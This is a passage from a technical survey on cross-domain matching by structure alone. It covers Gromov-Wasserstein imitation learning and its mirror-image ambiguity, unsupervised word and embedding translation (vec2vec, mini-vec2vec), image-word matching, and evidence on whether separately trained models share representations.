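Fickinger and colleagues' main theorem concerns two tasks that are exact copies of each other. An isometry φ carries the expert's states to the agent's, and an isometry ψ does the same for actions. Together they preserve the reward, the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. The learner doesn't need to know either map. The theorem says that if a policy minimises the distance to an optimal expert policy, it is isometric to an optimal policy for the agent. The proof has four steps:

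1. Carry the expert's occupancy measure to the agent's world with φ and ψ. The result still obeys the agent's dynamics, so some policy π* of the agent produces it.
2. This π* is optimal. It earns what the expert earns, and if another policy earned more, carrying that policy back to the expert's world would beat the expert.
3. φ and ψ together preserve distances between state-action pairs, so π* is isometric to the expert's policy.
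4. The distance from the expert to π* is therefore zero, and the policy that GWIL finds must also have distance zero. It is then isometric to the expert's policy, and so to π*.

The isometry in step 4 comes from distances alone. The maps φ and ψ preserve the reward by assumption, but the final isometry need not. The reward appears in the proof only to show that one of the policies at distance zero is optimal, which leaves open whether the learner finds that one. (Fickinger and colleagues define isometric policies by distances only, but a distance of zero also requires the visit frequencies to match.)

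Suppose the expert starts in cell 3 of the corridor, walks to cell 1 and stays there, so that its occupancy measure has most of its weight on cell 1. When both sets of data are fixed, this kind of imbalance rules out the mirror image. But an imitator chooses which cells to visit. If it starts in C, walks to E and stays there, it produces a mirrored occupancy measure with the same frequencies, and the distance is zero. In imitation, the mirror-image solution therefore depends on whether the agent's own world is symmetric around its starting point, however lopsided the demonstration is.

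### A maze, a cartpole and a walker

In the first experiment, which met the theorem's conditions, a point-shaped agent had to cross a mirror image of the expert's maze. Fickinger and colleagues argue from the maze's geometry that every policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal in that maze. GWIL learned an optimal route, but this test could not have exposed the ambiguity.

In the second, the expert swung a pendulum upright, and the agent had to do the same with a pole on a moving cart. The pendulum has three state dimensions and the cartpole has five, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent still learned the swing-up. A reflection would probably do no harm here either, since the pole ends upright whether it swings up from the left or the right.

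In the third experiment, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. With some random seeds it learned to run forwards and with others backwards, both times with a cheetah-like gait. Fickinger and colleagues treat the two results as members of one isometry class, of which only the forward runner is optimal. They show one example of each but do not report how often each occurred. The walker's and cheetah's bodies are not isometric, and the walker's front and back probably differ a little, so the two gaits may not score exactly the same.

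They propose running several seeds to find an optimal policy. If each run had an even chance of going forwards, five runs would include at least one forward runner about 97% of the time. Someone must still identify the forward runner, and the pseudo-reward helps little because it measures only how well the distances match. The demonstration doesn't settle it either, because it shows the cheetah running in a particular direction but nothing in the data links that direction to one of the walker's.

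The missing information has to come from a person who watches the result, a velocity reading with a known sign, or the task's own reward. When there are only two candidates, a single look is enough, which is much less work than designing a reward for running. Choosing correctly becomes harder if there are many symmetries or if the wrong behaviour is not obvious to an observer.

Fickinger and colleagues also tested GWIL with an added task reward, which the agent earned only at the end of a maze. The agent did about as well as one given a demonstration by an agent with the same body. They present this as a way to learn when rewards are rare, but the reward would also penalise any mirrored route that missed the goal.

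### What the order of events adds

The coupling treats a trajectory as an unordered collection of steps, so shuffling the steps changes neither the distances between them nor the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. For example, a runner who speeds up might be at positions 1, 2 and 4 at three successive moments, and a runner who slows down on the way back might be at 4, 2 and 1. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two runs is zero because they contain the same positions.

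Adding the time step to each state doesn't rule out the mirror-image solution, because reversing time is itself a reflection and preserves the interval between any two steps. Fickinger and colleagues suggest adding it for a different purpose, to tell repeated states apart.

Cohen, Luise and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces*, restrict the coupling instead. Their method, Gromov dynamic time warping, matches the first steps of the two series with each other, does the same for the last steps, and never goes backwards. It can match one step with several, so the series may have different lengths or speeds. The distance is zero exactly when an isometry carries one series to the other in the same order, apart from repeated steps. The distance therefore separates 1, 2, 4 from 4, 2, 1, because the first gap is 1 in one series and 2 in the other.

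The time-aware distance rules out a sequence reversed in time but not a mirrored one. It does not separate 1, 2, 4 from 5, 4, 2, which is the same accelerating run in the opposite direction. The backward walker is also a mirrored case. Cohen, Luise and colleagues saw this when they trained a generator to draw handwritten digits stroke by stroke. The digits were much better formed than those from ordinary time warping, but they were rotated and reflected.

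They also used the method for imitation. The demonstration was a 32-by-32-pixel video of a car driving in a spiral, and the agent was a point in the plane. The agent learned to move in a spiral without being given a trajectory in its own coordinates. By their theorem, clockwise and anticlockwise spirals would have satisfied the objective equally well.

### Features that can break a tie

Another approach is to add something that one can compare across the domains. The fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance minimises

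(1 − α) · Σ c(x, y) u(x, y) + α · Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where c(x, y) measures how much x and y differ in some common feature and α sets the balance. If the feature is the time since the start, matching an early step with a late one becomes expensive, which rules out time reversal. A mirrored run reaches corresponding positions at the same times, so its cost remains zero. To rule that out, the feature must differ between the two directions, as signed velocity does. The user then has to know which sign in one domain means the same as which sign in the other, and that is the very fact the mirror image gets wrong.

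Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, deal with data that have no common features. They point out that there are infinitely many isometries and that users rarely want all of them. Turning a 6 upside down, for instance, makes it a 9 without changing any distance between its points. Their augmented distance adds a term that matches features as well as items:

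α · Σ |d_X(x_i, x_k) − d_Y(y_j, y_l)|² u_ij u_kl + (1 − α) · Σ (x_ik − y_jl)² u_ij v_kl.

In the second sum, x_ik is the value of feature k for item i, and v is a coupling between the features of the two domains. The term is zero only if reordering the rows and columns of the two data tables makes them identical. A general rotation mixes features, which no reordering can do, so at most finitely many symmetries remain.

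Matching by distances can leave a left-right flip undetected, because flipping every image in a collection only reorders the pixels and so preserves the distances between images. When Demetci and colleagues matched 1,000 digits from MNIST with 1,000 from USPS, another digit collection, their method reduced confusion between 6s and 2s, an error they attribute to reflection. Giving the method more information about which pixels correspond improved the matches further.

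They also matched photographs encoded by two different networks and used the matches to transfer object labels. The augmented distance was more accurate than plain Gromov-Wasserstein on eight of nine tasks when α was tuned, but on only four when α was fixed at 0.5. They tuned α for accuracy, so part of the advantage came from labels that a user without known matches would not have.

### A tie is different from a failed search

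A wrong match can also occur because the solver did not find the best coupling. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) shows that computing this distance between finite spaces is a non-convex problem for any input, so a descent method may stop before it reaches the best coupling.

The corridor shows that the matching problem is not convex. The coupling halfway between the intended map and its mirror image matches cell 1 half with A and half with E, and so on for the other cells. Both maps have a cost of 0, so if the problem were convex, the midpoint would too. Its cost is 2.24, more than four times that of exchanging cells 1 and 2. A solver that has settled on one map would therefore have to pass through higher-cost couplings to reach the other along the straight line between them.

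A map that exchanges the two end cells and leaves cells 2, 3 and 4 in place has an objective value of 1.28. This map is a saddle point: no small change to the coupling lowers the objective to first order, but moving towards the mirror image lowers it in proportion to the square of the step. A solver that follows the gradient can stall there. GWIL uses such a solver, the conditional gradient method, so some of its errors could arise this way.

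The stalled map has a cost of 1.28 when 0 is possible, so restarting the solver and keeping the lowest-cost result will help. Restarting won't help with the mirror image, which already has a cost of 0 and will come up about as often as the intended map. When the domains are not exact copies, the lowest possible cost is above zero and usually unknown, so a stalled solver is harder to recognise.

Better solvers can remove that doubt. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2026) describes methods based on semidefinite relaxations, which replace the problem with a convex one. These methods often find and certify the global optimum, but they need much more computation. *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* (2023) gives a method that does the same for one-to-one matches in low-dimensional spaces. A certificate proves that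 no coupling has a lower objective value, but the mirror image would receive the same certificate as the intended map.

Researchers have long called the general problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to solve every case. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov-Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) found that the usual arguments for this go in the wrong direction. They show that Gromov-Wasserstein belongs to a class containing hard problems, but many easy problems belong to such classes too. A proof has to rewrite a known hard problem as a Gromov-Wasserstein problem, as *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* does. Such results explain why searches fail but not why ties occur, since ties occur even in a corridor small enough to check by hand.

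On a line, the two leading candidates are usually a map and its reverse. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) stated that, when comparing squared distances, the best one-to-one match between two sets of points is always either sorted or reversed order. *On Assignment Problems Related to Gromov-Wasserstein Distances on the Real Line* (2022) found an artificial counterexample, but its numerical tests suggest that the claim often holds. If the points are unevenly spaced, the two orders have different errors, and the distances can be used to choose between them. With unsquared distances, matching the points 1, 2 and 4 to a copy of themselves gives an error of 0 in sorted order and 4/9 in reversed order.

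### Where the method stands in 2026

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, survey work up to April 2026. GWIL is the only entry for imitation across domains in their table of representative imitation methods. They recommend Gromov-Wasserstein only when no sensible cost between the domains exists. Otherwise, they consider it simpler and usually more stable to learn a common representation and use ordinary optimal transport in that representation. If some matching pairs are available, keypoint-guided transport is another option.

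The amount of computation is one reason for their caution, although Fickinger and colleagues found it manageable. GWIL's running time depended mainly on the number of steps in a trajectory rather than the robot's dimension, and in the maze it was of the same order as ordinary optimal transport's.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the coupling itself. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which simple rewards for staying near the expert's states performed as well as optimal transport rewards on broad benchmarks. Those simple rewards require a distance between the agent's states and the expert's. Cross-domain imitation lacks such a distance, so the comparison isn't direct evidence against GWIL. The survey lists imitation across different domains among the settings where researchers have yet to establish whether the coupling is necessary.

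The survey also describes PEARL, a 2024 method that uses Gromov-Wasserstein to transfer human preferences between tasks. People compare pairs of trajectories in a source task. PEARL couples those trajectories with trajectories from a target task, then labels each target pair by combining the source labels, giving more weight to source pairs that match it more closely.

A tie between couplings could reverse these labels. With two equally weighted trajectories in each task, each side has only one distance to compare, so the identity and the swap always match the distances equally well. If people preferred the first source trajectory to the second, the swap would transfer the opposite preference to the target task. Larger sets have more distances to match, so an exact tie is unlikely unless the tasks have a symmetry.

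## Translating between embedding spaces without paired examples

The mirror-image solution requires a domain with a symmetry, and collections of words and texts seem to have few symmetries. Matching by structure alone has worked most clearly on embeddings of such collections. An embedding is the vector a neural network uses to represent an input, and similar inputs usually have nearby vectors. Two separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, so one can't compare the vector for "cat" in one with the vector for "cat" in the other. The learner has to find a map between the two spaces from the two sets of vectors, without knowing which vectors correspond.

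### Word translation without a dictionary

Earlier researchers had noticed that word embeddings have similar shapes in different languages, and had used about 5,000 known translations to learn linear maps between them. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) learned the maps without known translations. They started from 300-dimensional word vectors that a standard algorithm had learned from each language's Wikipedia.

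The method first learns a 300-by-300 matrix W by adversarial training. A correction after each update keeps W close to orthogonal, so it can do little more than rotate or reflect the source embeddings, which preserves the distances between them. Like CycleGAN, the method matches distributions, but it chooses from a far smaller set of maps.

The method then refines W. It translates the most frequent words, keeps the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours, and treats them as a dictionary. If the columns of X and Y are the vectors of these pairs, the orthogonal matrix that brings WX closest to Y is

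W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

Some vectors, called hubs, are close to a great many others and would turn up as the translation of far too many words. Conneau and colleagues therefore score a source word x and a target word y by

2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y),

where each r is the average similarity between a vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r and so gets a lower score.

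Tests of the method used 1,500 words per language pair. Accuracy is the share of these words for which the top-scoring of 200,000 candidates was a correct translation.

| From English to | Adversarial step only | After refinement | With a 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.7% | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 77.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 70.1% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 37.2% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
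| Chinese | 23.4% | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 18.6% | 28.2% | 29.3% |

For Spanish, French and German, the method did slightly better without a dictionary than with one. For Russian and Chinese it fell 8 to 10 points behind, but it was still right far more often than chance would allow. (The Esperanto scores are low for every method partly because the test dictionary ignores words with several meanings.)

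Conneau and colleagues also found a way to recognise a good map without known translations. They averaged the similarity between each of the 10,000 most frequent source words and its proposed translation. This average rose and fell with the true accuracy during training, so they used it to decide when to stop and which settings to keep. No such score could have identified the forward-running walker in the previous section.

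### Distant languages and mismatched texts

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the same method on languages that Conneau's group had not tried. They compared it with a simple alternative that treats words spelled identically in both languages as known pairs and then applies the same refinement.

| Language pair | No known pairs | Identical spellings as pairs |
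|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The zeros are probably due mostly to the search, rather than to differences in shape between the word clouds of distant languages. The second column shows that a rotation can translate 43% of the Greek test words, so a useful map exists. Without any known pairs, about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek also did as well as the Turkish runs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes a later method that reliably aligns even English and Finnish without a discriminator. The method compares each word's ordered list of similarities to the other words, which can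 be computed without any known translations.

The shapes do differ, though. Søgaard and colleagues drew graphs linking each word to its nearest neighbour for ten samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations. The English and Spanish graphs had the same links in only one of the ten samples, but a single changed link is enough to fail this test. Their graded measure, which compares the leading eigenvalues of the two graphs, is more informative. Its correlation with translation accuracy across the eight language pairs had a magnitude of 0.89.

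The source of the text mattered as much as the language. Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. English–Spanish translation worked when both languages used the same type of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they did not. Accuracy also fell from 81.9% to zero when the Spanish vectors came from a different embedding algorithm (cbow instead of skip-gram), even though both sets came from Wikipedia.

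Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised the accuracy to 13.5% for Estonian, 15.3% for Finnish and 24.2% for Greek, but lowered it to 50.3% for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the larger vectors had captured rare peculiarities of the three harder languages. If so, discarding detail made the embedding spaces more alike but also removed information that was useful for Spanish.

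### vec2vec

Word translation is easier because both vocabularies have words for mostly the same things. In May 2025, Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed this overlap in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their system, vec2vec, translates embeddings of whole passages between models that have processed entirely different passages. They were encouraged by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large models converge on similar representations.

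Each model X has an input adapter A_X, a small network that carries its embeddings into a shared latent space, and an output adapter B_X that carries them back out. A network T, common to both models, sits in the middle. The translator from X to Y is

g = B_Y ∘ T ∘ A_X,

and the return translator is f = B_X ∘ T ∘ A_Y. The training loss combines four requirements:

- Discriminators compare translated embeddings with real ones, and also compare the two models' codes in the latent space.
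- An embedding that enters the latent space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged, so B_X(T(A_X(x))) ≈ x.
- The two translators should be cycle-consistent.
- Translation should preserve the similarity of any two embeddings, so g(x)·g(x′) ≈ x·x′.

(The printed formula for the last requirement compares similarities in one batch of texts with those in a translated batch of different texts. Those similarities have no reason to agree, so the version given here is probably what they meant.)

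Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. For testing, they embedded 8,192 new passages at a time with both models, translated one set of embeddings, and ranked the other model's embeddings by similarity to each translation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations for which the other model's embedding of the same passage ranked first. The mean rank of that matching embedding is 1 for a perfect translator and about 4,096 for a random one.

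Across all 20 ordered pairs of five text models, top-1 accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%, and average cosine similarity to the true embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Accuracy was lowest for E5 to GTR (82%) and GTR to E5 (84%).

However, six of the 20 pairs are weak evidence because their embeddings already match with 99% or 100% accuracy without translation. These are the pairs among E5, GTE and Stella, which all derive from the same older network, BERT. The other 14 pairs are stronger evidence because their accuracy rises from zero without translation to between 82% and 100% with vec2vec.

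Matching accuracy is a better guide to translation quality than cosine similarity. In translating from Granite to GTE, an optimal transport method had a cosine similarity of 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87, but its top-1 accuracy was zero, compared with 95% for vec2vec. A model's embeddings tend to share a large component, so a translation can be close to its target on average while containing little information about the particular passage.

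Training was unreliable. Jha and colleagues did 15 runs for a related pair of models and 15 for an unrelated pair, and counted a run as successful if it reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data. Fourteen runs succeeded for the related pair but only three for the unrelated one. At the unrelated pair's success rate, five runs would include at least one success about 67% of the time, and ten runs about 89%. The main results come from the best of several runs, and someone with no paired examples would need a score like Conneau's to find that run.

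This unreliability also makes the experiments that remove components harder to interpret. Removing any one of the round-trip loss, the similarity loss or the latent discriminators reduced GTE-to-GTR accuracy from 91% to zero. Jha and colleagues conclude that each component is critical. But they give one result for each version, and most runs on an unrelated pair may fail even with every component in place.

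Results were much weaker for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together. Accuracy was 0% to 35% when translating into CLIP's space and 0% to 72% when translating out of it. The translators also did poorly on hospital records, where accuracy for the 14 unrelated pairs ranged from 1% to 60%, though on tweets it never fell below 53%. In all these tests, both models' training passages came from the same collection, so the results don't show whether vec2vec could learn from mismatched collections, where word translation had failed.

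In a privacy test, translated embeddings alone revealed some information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

### A simpler method that rarely fails

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got better results with no adversarial training, and with a map that is little more than a rotation. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract each model's average embedding and scale all vectors to the same length.
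2. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and find the assignment of one model's clusters to the other's that best preserves the similarities between cluster centres. Repeat this 30 times, since any single attempt may go wrong.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarities to the matched centres. These descriptions are comparable across models, so average the 50 closest embeddings in the other model to get an approximate partner.
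4. Fit a rotation to these approximate pairs, then improve it by repeatedly translating, finding new neighbours and fitting again.

A standard solver can match 20 clusters to 20 others in seconds, even though there are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible assignments. Matching thousands of individual passages is much harder. Jha and colleagues tried Gromov-Wasserstein matching on individual embeddings, and its accuracy on unrelated models was close to zero even when both sets contained the same texts.

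| From | To | vec2vec, top-1 | vec2vec, mean rank | mini-vec2vec, top-1 | mini-vec2vec, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 99% | 1.19 | 99% | 1.02 |
| Stella | GTR | 100% | 1.10 | 96% | 1.10 |
| GTR | GTE | 93% | 2.31 | 98% | 1.05 |
| GTE | GTR | 91% | 2.64 | 98% | 1.04 |
| GTR | E5 | 84% | 2.88 | 98% | 1.06 |
| E5 | GTR | 82% | 2.56 | 96% | 1.10 |

Mini-vec2vec was 96% to 100% accurate on all 20 pairs. It used 60,000 passages instead of two million, and a run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. Dar found failures only between GTE and GTR. They were rarer with 30 clusters than with 20, and even the failed runs were about 90% accurate.

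Three runs on each pair gave almost identical results, although their first rough alignments differed. If a very different map had fitted the data equally well, some runs would probably have produced it. The failed vec2vec runs therefore look like failures of adversarial training, unlike the walkers that ran backwards because two maps fitted equally well.

### Matching images with words

Matching passages from one collection is easy in one respect, because both models process the same kind of data. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match images with words. For each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of all the images and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming the class. They then looked for the one-to-one assignment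 of image classes to names that best preserved the distances between classes.

Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough to check all of them. The table gives the share of classes that the best-fitting assignment labeled correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A random assignment would get 10% right on average.

| Vision model | With all-mpnet-base-v2 | With All-Roberta-large-v1 |
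|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.5% | 47.0% |
| DeiT | 28.5% | 59.0% |
| DINOv2 | 69.5% | 100% |

The perfect score is striking because DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels. But Schnaus and colleagues tested 32 vision models with 27 language models, and someone without the correct matches would not know which pair of models to trust.

Part of the difficulty is again finding the best assignment. For DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large-v1, the best assignment was always entirely correct, but two common solvers that stop at local optima matched only 33.5% and 38% of the classes correctly.

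A better search would not improve the accuracy for CLIP with all-mpnet-base-v2. The 20.5% is the accuracy of the best-fitting assignment out of all 3,628,800 possible ones, so a mostly wrong assignment preserves the distances better than the correct one does. For DeiT with the same language model, one local solver found assignments that fitted worse than the best one but were more accurate, at 40%.

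Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets, reaching high accuracy on some with up to about 40 classes. They had used the true pairing to select these sets, choosing classes whose distances agreed. The result shows that such sets exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find one without knowing the true pairing.

They also built an image classifier that uses no labelled images. It clusters the images and then matches the clusters with class names. Its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.1%. With DeiT, accuracy was 45.4%, but it would have been 84.6% if every cluster had received the right name, so most of the errors came from the matching.

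### Why so few rearrangements fit

None of these methods could work on a perfectly round cloud of points, because every rotation of it would fit equally well. If the cloud followed a bell curve with a different width along each axis, most rotations would no longer fit, but flipping any axis still would. In 300 dimensions, that leaves 2³⁰⁰ maps that fit equally well.

Conneau and colleagues matched only the averages and widths of the two clouds of word vectors, then tried to work out the directions of the axes, but this failed. They attribute the failure to the limited information in those statistics, whereas adversarial training can use every feature of the distribution. The finer shape of the cloud must therefore contain the information that identifies the right rotation. Real vocabularies have dense and sparse regions, clusters of unequal size and words with no close neighbours, and a wrong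 rotation misaligns these features.

Uneven distances between items can identify the items. Suppose that in one model cat and dog are 1 apart, dog and wolf 1.5, and cat and wolf 2, while aeroplane is 5 from each of them. With only cat, dog and aeroplane, one could exchange cat and dog without changing any distance. Adding wolf distinguishes them because it is closer to dog. If the four items are matched to a copy of themselves with cat and dog exchanged, the Gromov-Wasserstein sum is 0.0625. Exchanging dog and aeroplane instead gives 7.0625, which is 113 times as large.

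Aeroplane can be matched correctly even if the two models agree only roughly, but telling cat from dog depends on a small difference in their distances to wolf. If wolf is 1.5 from cat and 2 from dog in the second model, the reverse of the first, then swapping cat and dog fits perfectly and the correct match does not. An error of this kind could explain why the best-fitting assignment for CLIP was mostly wrong.

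Some of the unevenness is present before any learning. Schnaus and colleagues took images with their true captions and shuffled a growing share of the pairs. The agreement between image similarities and text similarities fell steadily as they shuffled more, even for untrained networks and raw pixels. They suggest this is because pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green behind many animals.

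The distances in the two models do not all have to agree. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, grouped pairs of texts by their distance in one model and measured how well the distances in each group correlated with those in another model. The correlation was above 0.8 for the closest texts in one collection, but near zero for distant texts. Their method therefore relies on short distances, and it needs 15 to 30 known pairs to start.

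This seems to conflict with Dar's success in matching whole clusters, which are far apart. The two results may be compatible, because distances within one group vary little by construction, which alone lowers the correlation. Averaging many texts into a cluster centre also removes much of the noise in individual distances.

### Where near-symmetries remain

Other kinds of words should cause trouble similar to that caused by category siblings like "cat" and "dog". Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are likely to be close together and at similar distances from other words. A series of numbers or years is reversible, like the five-cell corridor, so only its relations to other words can show which end is which.

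Matching whole vocabularies with a single rotation is less prone to these exchanges than matching ten class names. A reflection that exchanges "cat" and "dog" also moves "kitten", "puppy" and every other word that is closer to one than to the other. It fits well only if those words also exchange places with little error.

These predictions come from geometry. The accuracy figures count exchanged antonyms, siblings and numbers together with other mistakes, so they only limit how common such exchanges can be. For English–Spanish, Søgaard and colleagues report 85.5% accuracy for adjectives, a class that includes many antonyms, so at most 14.5% of the test adjectives can have been translated as their opposites. Accuracy was lowest for verbs, at 66.1%. The limits are much looser for English–Hungarian, where accuracy was 53.3% for adjectives and 25.4% for verbs. Conneau and colleagues mention an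 error in which the Esperanto word "mi", which means "I", was translated as "sorry".

The ranks in mini-vec2vec's results suggest that its errors are near misses. When it translated E5 embeddings to GTR, 96% of the true partners ranked first and the mean rank was 1.10, so the other 4% had an average rank of about 3.5 out of 8,192. Confusing two passages that close together may do little harm in a search engine. But a passage and its negation can also be close together, and top-1 accuracy counts confusing them the same as any other error.

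## Whether separately trained models share enough structure to be matched

Word translation without a dictionary and vec2vec both depend on separately trained models arranging their embeddings in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general reason to expect this. It conjectures that neural networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, images and texts both reflect the same world, and larger models trained on more tasks should recover more of it. The paper adds that this convergence could help people find maps between domains without paired data.

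The hope that separately trained models can be matched combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that items that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The second is that these similarities agree closely enough to work out which item in one model corresponds to which item in the other. The third is that the resulting pairing is correct for the particular items on which a goal depends. Most published measurements address only the first claim.

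### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by counting shared neighbours. They took n images with captions, embedded the images with a vision model and embedded the captions with a language model. For each pair i, let N_img(i) be the k pairs whose images are closest to image i, and N_text(i) the k pairs whose captions are closest to caption i. The score is

(1/n) Σ |N_img(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

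Suppose k is 3, and the nearest neighbours of a harbour photograph are photographs of a beach, a bridge and a ferry. If the nearest neighbours of its caption describe the bridge, the ferry and a fish market, the two lists share two of three items and this pair scores 2/3. If three other pairs score 1/3, 1/3 and 0, the average over the four is 1/3. The calculation uses the true pairing, so a high score does not show that anyone could have found the pairing without already knowing it.

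Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours compared for each. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images and ten neighbours, so unrelated models would score about 0.01. Their language and vision models scored at most 0.16, which means that they shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. The score rose as the language models improved. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real disagreement.

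Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes a world of discrete events that each modality records one-to-one. For some learners, the inner product of two events a and b equals log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], up to a constant, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. One-to-one recording preserves these probabilities, so such learners trained on images and on text end up with the same inner products. Real captions, however, leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings align but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the models are supposed to converge on.

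Other measures compare whole tables of similarities. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairwise distances in each model and correlates the two rankings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables of inner products K and L:

CKA = tr(KCLC) / √(tr(KCKC) · tr(LCLC)),

where C subtracts the averages. A CKA of 1 means that the two centred tables are proportional.

Large networks can score well on such measures by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA expected from unrelated embeddings grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of their dimension to the number of samples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favours deep models. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, repeated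 the whole calculation for each shuffle, including the search over layers, and counted only scores above what shuffling produced. The rise in similarity with model size then largely disappeared for the global measures, but the overlap of neighbours remained. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

### A denser set of neighbours

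Even the overlap of neighbours depends on how many items there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pairs. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

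A larger collection makes the test harder because each item has closer neighbours in each model. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model is a caption about the same make of car. Models can still pass the test, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. The score for vision and language also held steady when k was always set to 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the original experiment had measured agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about the neighbour overlap that remained after Gröger's correction.

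They also tested 55 language models to see whether stronger ones continue to align better with vision models. The newer models did not follow the earlier trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, where extrapolating the trend predicted their alignment less accurately than using their average alignment. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain language modelling.

Koepke and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. They used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The score fell as they added captions or images per item, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because it can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in how densely the two sides are sampled. A version of the measure that adapts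 the number of neighbours to the local density stayed stable.

To find out what vision and language models share, researchers compared them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, with generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions of variation. It reached only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which takes the whole ordering of distances into account. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words, so detail missing from the captions can't explain the whole gap.

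Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse semantics but not a representation. They describe the two modalities as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as each kind of organism perceives it. Their evidence for the coarse overlap is strong. The claim that the disagreement lies mainly within classes is less well supported, because vision and language models agreed on the ordering within a class at 77–85% of the level for two vision models, a higher percentage than for the overall ordering.

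### Why models might agree, and up to what

In October 2026, two theoretical papers derived conditions under which separately trained models should agree. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that sentences come from a hidden tree. Its upper levels hold abstract content that all languages share, and its lower levels hold wording that differs between languages. The best possible predictor of the next word works up from the observed words to the abstract levels and then back down. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, its representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers, and more similar when the languages share more levels.

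Transformers trained on artificial languages of this kind behaved as predicted, even when each was trained on only one of the two languages. The result is about neighbourhoods and does not show that the representations agree up to any particular class of maps.

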